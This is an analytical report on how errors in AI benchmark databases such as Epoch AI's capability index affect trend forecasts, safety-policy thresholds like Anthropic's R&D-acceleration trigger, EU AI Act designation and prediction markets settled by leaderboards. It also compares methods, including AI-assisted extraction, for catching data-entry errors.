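Most of this averaging happens inside the index, where each model has many scores. Averaging across the eight records reduces error less. If each record had an independent error of around 5 points, the forecast date would typically be off by about seven months, which is worse than when all eight share the same error. Independent errors can tilt the trend line, and the effect grows as the line extends two years beyond the data. With 16 quarterly records instead of eight, the typical error in the date falls to three or four months.

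A larger database reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones, such as those that several leaderboards copied from the same announcement. Costa's audit, in which one organisation supplied most of the measurements, shows that this kind of dependence is a risk.

An error that grows over time is the most likely to mislead a forecaster, because it changes both the slope and the starting level of the forecast and looks exactly like faster progress. METR's statistical mistake was of this type, inflating the scores of the strongest recent models the most. The faulty FrontierMath problems had the opposite effect, lowering the best models' scores the most.

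Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that refitting the index can also shift the values of models that nobody has retested. Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI table and 153.06 in the later frontier list, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress. The difference is harmless if a forecaster takes the whole series from one download, but combining values from two downloads adds an avoidable error of this size.

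### What the Rosetta Stone paper forecast

Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, published the original forecasts from this method in a paper funded by Google DeepMind. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. One unit on their capability scale equals roughly 24 ECI points, based on comparing GPT-5 (2.65 on their scale) with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81).

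The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The yearly rise equals about 13 ECI points, or the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend for three years and forecast a capability of around 4.4 by October 2028.

To make that number easier to interpret, they compared their capability values with METR's time horizons and fitted

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

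The paper forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Its formula is very sensitive to small errors. If a week means 168 hours, a capability of 4.5 gives about 17 weeks, but 4.4, the value in the text, gives about 11. That difference of 0.1 units is roughly two months of progress. Rounding may explain the mismatch. The formula also implies that horizons double about every four months, which matches a footnote in the paper, but the main text gives five.

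A wrong entry looks much worse in a forecast of time horizons than in one of capability. Epoch AI estimates that, when the index launched, 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. An error of 5 points in the latest model's score would therefore roughly double its implied horizon, but move the forecast date by only a few months.

Ho and colleagues also tested what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024. They chose that date as the hardest case because reasoning models were just arriving, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The trend line would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A single test can't show how reliable the method is in general, but in this case a one-year forecast would not have been badly wrong despite a change in how companies build models.

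### How well the trend survives changes to the data

In the most useful check for data errors, Ho and colleagues dropped a random selection of benchmarks and refitted the model, repeating this 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. No small group of benchmarks seems to be responsible for the trend. Changing which benchmark defined the zero point or how many benchmarks an AI model needed to be included made little difference.

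Dropping benchmarks at random is a good test for isolated faults, but it can't detect a fault that most of the benchmarks share. For example, the paper's data always used a model's highest score across settings, so all 100 refits did too.

Ho and colleagues did run one test for a shared error. If developers optimise for the benchmarks they report, or report selectively, models should look stronger on those benchmarks than on others. The test compared the two groups, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that their difficulty would be similar. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth, or about two and a half months.

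The difference was not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. This is weak reassurance, because only nine of the benchmarks that developers report were recent enough to use. A real bias of two or three months could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

An outside comparison supports the ECI's ranking of models. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, reports a correlation of 0.934 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962) between the ECI and Chatbot Arena ratings for 53 models. The two share no scores, because Epoch leaves Arena's ratings out of the index. However, the correlation would be just as high if every ECI were 5 points too high or if the whole scale were stretched by a quarter, so it is better evidence about which models are ahead than about how fast the frontier is moving.

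### Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

A trend line depends on the spacing between models' scores as well as their order. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The data can't prove this. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on testing AI with sequences of graded difficulty, points out that the scale chosen for a hidden quantity such as ability is arbitrary.

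The spacing between capability scores in the ECI comes partly from the S-shaped curve in its formula. On that curve, going from 50% to 60% on WeirdML takes 5 points of capability, while going from 85% to 95% takes 15. A different S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well but space the capability scores differently, so a steady gain of 15 points a year on one scale could be a slight acceleration on another.

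*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a capability scale to track the price of AI services after adjusting for quality. Ten benchmarks link its older models to its newer ones, and an audit in the same paper flagged six of these benchmarks as doubtful. When the paper removed the six and refitted the scale, the ranking of 496 models stayed the same, but the distances between them changed enough to slow the price index. This shows how much can depend on a few benchmarks that connect two periods, although, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't prove that the six were faulty. Dropping benchmarks at random, as Ho and colleagues did, would rarely remove six such links at once.

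In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) criticise the statistical method more generally. They simulated test results under 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks, and compared four ways of fitting item response models. Researchers developed the standard tools for exams that many people take, but AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, whose abilities may fall into clusters. Some older fitting methods became impractical on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

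Only part of this criticism applies to the ECI. Jiang and colleagues studied statistical models fitted to individual questions, whereas Epoch treats each benchmark as a single item. With 59 items and 264 AI models, Epoch doesn't have the problem of too many questions. It could still have the problem of unusual ability distributions, since companies release AI models in families with similar abilities. Epoch's approach also has a drawback that question-level statistical models avoid, because a benchmark's average score doesn't show which questions an AI model got right or whether any questions are broken.

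The ECI also reduces all skills to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photo was taken. If compilers add several new coding benchmarks in one year, models that are good at coding will rise in the index even if every entry is correct. Epoch added results from seven more benchmarks to it around July 2026.

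### Detecting an acceleration

A forecaster may care less about when a target will be reached than about whether progress has sped up. Data errors matter more for the second question, because measuring an acceleration means comparing two growth rates, each estimated from only part of the series.

An error in one record can distort an estimate of acceleration more than an estimate of the overall growth rate. If the eight quarterly records are split into two halves, both halves rise by 15 points a year when the data are correct. An error of +5 in the latest record raises the second half's rate to 21 points a year, an apparent acceleration of 40%. The same error in the first record lowers the first half's rate to 9, which makes the second half look 67% faster. Either error alone changes the growth rate of the full series by only 11%.

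Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve faster. They gave each model scores on a quarter of the benchmarks, fitted the index, and then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

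In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. Their simulated noise was independent across models. The false alarm rate could be higher with real data, because a change in testing software that raised the scores of all the newest models would be harder to distinguish from real progress.

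A real frontier series would also gain only one or two new records in two or three months, at the pace of the 13 set since September 2024. An early warning would therefore depend on new records, the entries whose errors move a forecast most.

On real data, the method put a breakpoint in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, a factor of 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2. Epoch AI later found a similar increase on the ECI scale, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The slower rate depends on ECI estimates from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns are highly uncertain.

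Estimates from 2023 aren't very precise either. GPT-4's ECI of 126.2 has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, the index rose by 5.8 points a year. That rate would be 8.6 if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval and 3.9 if it were at the top.

Epoch AI has looked for the ECI's acceleration in other measures. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which is smaller than the ECI's and six months later. Epoch AI also used a combined mathematics index, made from tests such as MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath, but those tests are part of the ECI too, so an error in them would affect both results. METR's horizons are a better check because METR runs its own tasks, although they are now also one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

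A real acceleration in 2024 is still the most likely explanation, since reasoning models arrived that year and did much better on many tests. Its size is less certain, because many of the benchmarks in the index date from 2024 or later and involve mathematics, coding or long tasks, which suit reasoning models. Some of the steeper slope may therefore come from the choice of tests.

### Data errors and the future of the trend

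All of these calculations assume that the trend continues, and a forecaster has much more reason to doubt that than to worry about most individual entries. A rise of 30 points takes 45 months at 8 points a year, the rate before the 2024 acceleration, but 24 months at 15 points a year, the rate after it. Someone who extended the old trend in April 2024 would have forecast that rise 21 months too late. That error is about five times the one caused by a latest record that is 5 points too high, and far larger than the week or so caused by random copying errors.

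| Source of error | Typical effect on a forecast of 30 more points |
|---|---|
| Random copying errors in 4% of entries | About a week |
| Latest record 5 points too high | 4 months |
| Error growing from 0 to 5 points over two years | 7 months |
| Growth speeds up by another 90% | 11 months |
| Growth falls back to 8 points a year | 21 months |

The statistical uncertainty in the growth rate falls between these extremes. Across Ho and colleagues' interval, the progress they expected in three years would take from two and a half years to a little over three and a half. The interval assumes a constant growth rate, but Ho and colleagues mention that slower growth in training compute could lower the rate and that AI systems doing AI research could raise it.

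*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes the case for a slowdown. It separates progress into improvements in the underlying language models and improvements in their ability to reason, and argues that new technologies tend to improve very fast when they first appear. Its model produces a curve similar to METR's data so far, but in that model exponential progress ends if there are no further breakthroughs. Records up to June 2026 show no obvious slowdown on the ECI, with Claude Fable 5 almost exactly on the trend line. This is evidence that a slowdown had not begun by then. But two curves can fit the same past scores and separate only later, so a forecaster who corrected every entry in the database still wouldn't know which one to extend.

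## What goes wrong when a leaderboard score triggers a safety rule or settles a forecast?

A forecaster who fits a line through 13 records can tolerate one bad entry, because the other 12 keep the line roughly where it was. But a rule for "any model that scores above 80" depends on a single score for each model. If that score is wrong, the decision can be wrong too, however accurate the rest of the database is.

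Very few safety rules depend directly on a public score. The closest examples are the EU's AI Act, which mentions benchmarks, and Anthropic's safety policy, which the company applies partly by using its own version of the ECI.

### Benchmarks in EU law

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable general models. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but it sets no such threshold for any benchmark.

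When the European Commission designates a model itself, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The list, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. Point (e) covers benchmarks, along with autonomy and access to tools. The Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, and for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. A wrong entry on a public leaderboard is therefore unlikely to decide a designation by itself.

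That would change if the Commission adopted a formula such as the one Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They would combine scores from a varied set of benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, into a weighted total. The weights come from principal components analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. The authority would choose a reference model to set the threshold and update the approach every six months.

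Under a formula like this, the setup differences described earlier would have legal consequences. Anthropic and Epoch AI got 65% and 55% for the same model on GPQA Diamond. In an equally weighted average of four benchmarks, that 10-point difference would change the result by 2.5 points.

A company that would normally advertise the higher of two defensible scores would also have a reason to prefer the lower one if it kept the company out of a regulated class. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore discuss ways to stop companies from underperforming on purpose. Keeping the highest score from any source inflates a trend, but it would be a sensible precaution for a safety rule.

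Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining a capability trigger with tests of specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. Adding a second trigger reduces the number of missed models only if either trigger is enough on its own. If each trigger independently misses half of borderline models, the pair misses 25% of them when either is enough and 75% when both must fire. Vanschoren also describes the safety benchmarks as still in development. Both proposals come from outside experts and are not Commission policy.

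### One score against a line

Suppose a rule should apply to every model with a true score of at least 80. Recorded scores contain errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model whose true score is 78 gets a recorded score above the line with probability

$$P(\text{error} > 2) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.25$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. A model at exactly 80 falls below the line half the time. To miss it only 5% of the time, the rule needs a safety margin of 1.645 × 3 = 4.9 points, which puts the trigger at 75.1.

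| True score | Chance of triggering at 80 | Chance of triggering at 75.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 82 | 75% | 99% |
| 80 | 50% | 95% |
| 78 | 25% | 84% |
| 75 | 5% | 49% |
| 70 | Under 0.1% | 5% |

The margin catches nearly all the models it should, but it also flags most models at 78 and about half of those at 75. Whether that is a good trade depends on what each mistake costs. If every true score is equally likely beforehand, expected cost is lowest when the rule triggers wherever

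$$P(\text{true score above the line}) > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

A margin of 4.9 points is then right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, 4.0 points is enough. A trigger that leads to two extra weeks of testing can have a wide margin. A wide margin is harder to set for a trigger that stops a release for months, because staff who have sat through several false alarms will want to narrow it.

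If the line is itself a measured score, such as a reference model's, the margin has to account for errors in both scores. If each error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the margin has to grow to 7.0. Authorities also need to know about systematic errors to choose a sensible margin. If a harness lowers the score of every answer set by ten points, a model with a true score of 80 will fall below the 75.1 trigger about 95% of the time.

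The risk of a falsely high score also rises with the number of models. If five models each have a true score of 78 and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one has a recorded score above 80 is 77%. A company checking its own next release faces the 25% risk for a single model, but anyone waiting for the first model in the world to pass 80 faces a risk closer to 77%.

### Anthropic's factor of two

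Anthropic uses an index called AECI to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research. It introduced the method in April 2026, in the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. AECI is the company's adaptation of the ECI, built mostly on internal benchmarks. To measure acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its own frontier series, much as Ho and colleagues did, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

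Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before the latest. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The company was checking for a twofold acceleration due to AI, so the choice of breakpoint could put the result above or below that threshold. With the latest breakpoint, the later slope depends on only two models, so an error in either model's score directly changes the ratio.

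Anthropic judged that its threshold had not been crossed, for four reasons. First, the researchers involved attributed the gains to human work when interviewed. Second, the slope reflected help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview. Third, staff reported being about four times as productive with the new model, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that much help, since experiments also need computing power. Fourth, several of the major discoveries first credited to the model turned out to be less significant than reported. Anthropic called the first reason its most direct evidence but also the one it could least substantiate in public.

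Two indexes can disagree about the same model even if nobody has entered a wrong score. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of the public ECI, while Anthropic's index showed an upward bend. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, leaving few that could measure the model's capability precisely.

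Anthropic then rewrote the threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the change.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic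 risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

METR made its own estimate for October 2026. Brinsa gives the main result as an AECI rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If the 1.5 to 2.8 interval is a 95% one and can be read as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is between 40% and 56%, depending on how one handles the interval's lopsided shape. METR is surely right to suggest that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

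A small error could decide such a case. In the last section's made-up series of eight quarterly records, the earlier half rises 15 points a year. If the later half rose 1.9 times as fast, adding 1.25 points to the latest record would bring the ratio to 2. By comparison, the 90% interval for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public ECI extends more than 4 points on each side. One miscopied benchmark score would rarely move an index with hundreds of benchmarks by 1.25 points, but a new testing setup for the latest model might.

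The result is equally sensitive to the choice of baseline. A current rate of 29 points a year is 2.07 times a baseline of 14, but 1.93 times a baseline of 15. METR compared the recent rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger. Anthropic's policy makes a stricter comparison, using the fastest sustained earlier rate.

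Even a perfect index couldn't show whether the second condition was met. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If progress had exactly doubled, AI's share would be a 1.8-fold speed-up. Such a doubling would probably satisfy the July wording, which requires overall progress to double, but it would fall short of the doubling due to AI that Anthropic was looking for in April.

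People who had seen roughly the same public figures drew different conclusions. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view a few days later. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he accepts the company's other risk decisions for its November model, at least tentatively, but objects to the one on automated research.

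### How much depends on judgement

Companies can reply that public scores play a small part in these decisions, and they are mostly right. Anthropic wrote that the most important factor in its April decision was daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It also judged Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, to be well below its human researchers and engineers. For a copying mistake in Epoch's public data to change such a decision, it would have to shift a result that also draws on hundreds of internal benchmarks, and people who work with the model every day would have to believe that result.

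In other areas, aggregated scores play almost no part. Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns whether a model can replace rare experts. The evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, came from exercises with specialists. In one, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also define their levels by what a model could do. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers a model that could help a novice create a known threat.

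Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and relied mainly on tests with real software. An older test, Cybench, was no longer informative because the model solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran. Anthropic also warns that the figures in its Cybench chart may differ from earlier ones, because it had found successful attempts marked as failures. A safety rule tied to Cybench would have used scores that were too low, so it might not have triggered when it should have.

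But judgement also produces errors, and they are harder to measure. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. By October, staff answering informal polls said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure is hard to compare with METR's estimate that the models were improving twice as fast. Mowshowitz calls these threshold decisions "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well.

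Outside reviewers also depend on the company's numbers. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR had much better access for its longer investigation, which covered about 11 weeks of internal data, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

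The index is one of the few parts of the argument that outsiders can examine, and the company's internal benchmarks are not public. Errors in the index may affect the company's decision less than they affect outsiders' ability to challenge it.

### Markets settled by a leaderboard

Forecast questions are different, because people write them so that nobody has to use judgement. The number on the named page settles the question, even if it is a poor measure of the model.

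Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, has used LMArena's ratings to settle many questions. LMArena can show ratings with or without "style control", an adjustment for features such as answer length and formatting that influence voters. Polymarket's rules on which version counts have differed between markets.

| Market | What decides it | Style control | If there is a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
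| Top company, 30 September 2025 | Highest score | On | Alphabetical order of companies |
| Best model, 17 April 2026 | Highest score | Off | Alphabetical order of models |
| Best model, 8 May 2026 | Best rank | Off | Higher score |
| Any model reaches a set score by 31 December 2026 | Score at any time before the deadline | Off | Not needed |

The rules for the first three are in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, *Best AI model on April 17?* and *Best AI model on May 8?*. Between April and May, the deciding column changed from "Score" to "Rank". That should seldom change the winner, because the model with the highest score normally also has the best rank, but it could matter when two models have the same score. In April, alphabetical order, including suffixes such as "-thinking", would have broken the tie, while in May a difference in rank would have broken it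 first.

Style control is more likely to change the answer. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* describes a market that uses the style-adjusted ratings. That market and one that uses the unadjusted ratings can both resolve correctly from the same site at the same moment, yet pay out on different companies. Either market's odds estimate the chance that a company will rank first on the ratings that market uses, so it is a mistake to quote them as the chance that the company "has the best AI".

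Close races also depend on luck. With 3,000 votes each, chance alone moves a rating by about 6 points. If one model is truly 5 points better than another and both ratings have 6-point errors, the worse model will be ahead 28% of the time. Leading models often have more than 3,000 votes, which reduces the risk. A trader who understands this will give the better model less than a 100% chance of finishing ahead, even when certain which model is better.

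The market on reaching a set score is even more exposed. Under the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, a single model above the line is enough. A new model with 3,000 votes that is truly 5 points short has a 20% chance of showing a score above the line at any one check. Its rating changes as votes come in, so it may get several chances to cross the line, and so may every rival near it. The market could pay out on a lucky early score even if later votes corrected it. It had 378 traders and a volume of $89,000.

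Naming errors can also decide a market. In the May market, nobody could add a model after trading opened, and any unlisted model counted as "Other". If LMArena lists a new version under a slightly different name, someone has to decide whether it is the model in the market. This is the same entity matching problem, but now traders' money depends on the answer.

Even a company's own documents can briefly name the wrong model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Two days later, the company changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench. Someone who used the card to settle a forecast on 10 June could have read a figure correctly and still credited the wrong model.

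### When the source changes or disappears

Rules about a missing leaderboard can also contradict each other. If LMArena closed permanently, the market on whether a model will reach a set score would resolve to "No", whatever AI could do by then, while the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* would have that market use another source. A price of 90% in the first market therefore includes the traders' view of whether LMArena will still be running at the end of the year.

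This happened to Papers With Code, a site that many people relied on. Forecasters had suggested its tables as a reference for questions such as when an open model would match GPT-4's score on MMLU. In 2025, its address began redirecting to GitHub, a site that hosts code. A post on the CSPaper forum at the time complained that the data was on GitHub but the best results on each benchmark were no longer tracked.

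The frozen archive can still show whether a model had reached a score before the site closed, if a volunteer recorded that score, but it doesn't cover later results. An old question is also unlikely to specify whether the relaunched site, which has the same name, counts as the same source. Whoever settles the question has to decide, possibly after seeing which side each choice favours.

A source that is still being updated can cause the same trouble by changing its method. The Manifold question about the highest ECI score in 2026 was open when Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian method in November. The question's rules allow for such a change, which is better than having no rule, but they make the outcome depend on judgement again. A drop like the 0.93 points that Gemini 3 Pro lost between two of Epoch's tables could move the top model from just above 170 to just below it and change the answer.

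Corrected benchmarks create the largest gaps. Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether any model would exceed 70% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath by the end of the year. The faulty problems would probably have kept every model below 70% on the original version, but Claude Fable 5 scored well above that on the corrected version. Unless the question specified a version, Epoch's own pages could support either answer.

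## Which checks reduce the errors, and by how much?

The best-tested protection against copying errors is having a second person check the first person's entries against the source, or extract the same data separately and resolve any discrepancies with the first person.

Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues (2006) compared verification with separate extraction in *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction*. The title is slightly misleading because, as Mathes and colleagues explain, a second person verified the "single" extractor's entries. Verification led to 21.7% more errors than separate extraction but took 36.1% less time. Mathes and colleagues call the 21.7% a risk difference, although the original abstract gives it as a relative difference. If separate extraction gets 15% of items wrong, verification would get about 18% wrong under the relative reading and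 about 37% under the risk-difference reading. With either method, none of the six pooled results differed significantly from the reference.

A later experiment, reported in *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), found a smaller gap. Twenty-six pairs of people each extracted data from six articles, using each of three methods on two articles.

| Method | Items wrong | Time per article |
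|---|---|---|
| One person extracts, another verifies | 16% | Shortest |
| The same, with software that links each item to its place in the article | 17% | 20 minutes longer |
| Two people extract separately and settle differences | 15% | 66 minutes longer |

An early report by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, gives a median of 121 items per study. For a study with that many items, separate extraction prevents about one more error than verification does, but takes more than an hour of extra work.

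The trial had no group in which people worked alone, so it can't show how much verification itself helps. Its protocol, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, cites an error rate of about 30% for people working alone, regardless of experience. That suggests verification has a large benefit, but the rate comes from a different study.

In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 100 participants extracted data on side effects and other harms from medical trials. Cross-checking cut the share of studies with an error by about a third, from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug treatments and from 59.90% to 39.54% for other treatments. The participants were probably less practised than working reviewers, since Xu and colleagues found errors in only 17% of published trial records.

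Cross-checking misses a mistake if both people make it. People also disagree about what to record. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* describes an audit that corrected roughly a third of the "data sharing" labels it examined, mostly because the original reviewers had understood the definition differently. A leaderboard's compilers could avoid some of this disagreement with a written rule, such as "record GPQA Diamond, one attempt, no tools".

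Mathes and colleagues suggest using double extraction only for the data that the conclusions depend on. For a leaderboard, that would mean having two people enter the scores of record-setting models and one person enter the rest.

### Language models as extractors and checkers

A language model can also extract the data first, with a person then verifying it. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues tested this in six ongoing medical reviews, with 9,341 data items from 63 studies (*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, 2025). The model and person together got 9.0% of items wrong, compared with 11.0% for people alone, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The models were versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

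Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a small randomized trial with OpenAI's o3. People who used the model's summaries finished 7.9 minutes faster on average, but the 95% interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. The assessor found no errors with or without the model. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because finding no errors in the nine tasks that used the model is compatible with an error rate of up to 28%. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of a typical one.

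Results vary much more when nobody checks the model's work. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude made 98 errors in 1,873 items (5%) and took 89 seconds per trial, which typically takes 15 to 20 minutes by hand. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports 92% accuracy. The AI took about three and a half hours, while two people took 32 hours. But in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, accuracy was only 73%.

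The errors often cluster in a few fields. Of Claude's 98 errors, 79 were in the number of participants. In the metabolic study, accuracy was 100% for patients' heights and weights but 57.6% for the time since infection. A leaderboard's compiler could run a small pilot to find the fields with the most errors, then have people check those fields in every entry. Benchmark names would be a good field to start with, because Reuel and colleagues' software often matched them wrongly.

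Researchers have also tried using AI models as the second extractor. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* tests ChatGPT and the research tool Elicit as replacements for one of the two human extractors, and *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* concludes that ChatGPT-4o can fill that role. But a model that usually agrees with a person may not be good at catching that person's mistakes. The clearest evidence that AI can catch them comes from FrontierMath, where an AI-assisted review found many faults that human reviewers had missed.

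*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the plan for a study of Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes it as unknown whether a model can reliably find and correct its own extraction errors. Until someone tests this, it seems safer to have a different model check the extractions and a person settle the disagreements.

### What leaderboards can do

Leaderboards use or propose several other measures, but the papers that recommend them don't compare error rates before and after.

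Of these measures, the 2019 trial tested only a *source link for every entry*, which didn't reduce errors. The links are still worth having because they make later checks much easier. A useful link leads to the exact table and includes the date of access, since a web page can change after someone copies a score from it.

Requiring contributors to report settings such as temperature would exclude many existing results, because contributors often leave them out. Every Eval Ever makes these settings optional, though it requires the model, the source and the evaluation software. Its automatic check also can't detect a wrong number, such as a 56 that should be a 65.

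Recording evaluation settings helps people avoid false comparisons. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 when the calculation averages over tokens and 8.79 when it averages over words, although the model's predictions are identical. Without a field for the type of average, a forecaster could mistake the difference for a change in quality.

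*Permanent records with explicit corrections* keep old analyses reproducible. In Every Eval Ever, a maintainer can mark a faulty record as retracted, with a reason, or as disputed while people argue about it, but the record stays in the database. Batzner and colleagues call this procedure a proposal because nobody had yet disputed a contribution. Forecasters who don't filter out superseded records will count both the wrong score and its replacement.

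*Rerunning models in-house* removes copying errors and reduces dependence on what developers choose to publish. The strongest argument for it is that it reveals faults in the original results, which comparing scores with their source cannot do. But testers can make new mistakes, as when Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at the wrong effort level.

### What a rerun of HELM found

HELM is Stanford's collection of benchmarks, with published prompts and answers. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of its benchmarks on three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, which gave them 42 comparisons with the official results. They compared the scores question by question, matching questions by a fingerprint computed from the text of each prompt and its correct answer.

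In three comparisons, both sides had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions matched. All three involved Entity-Matching, a test built from pairs of product listings. HELM picks the questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed so that everyone should get the same ones. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different rows. Anyone who matched the questions by ID would have unknowingly compared answers to unrelated questions.

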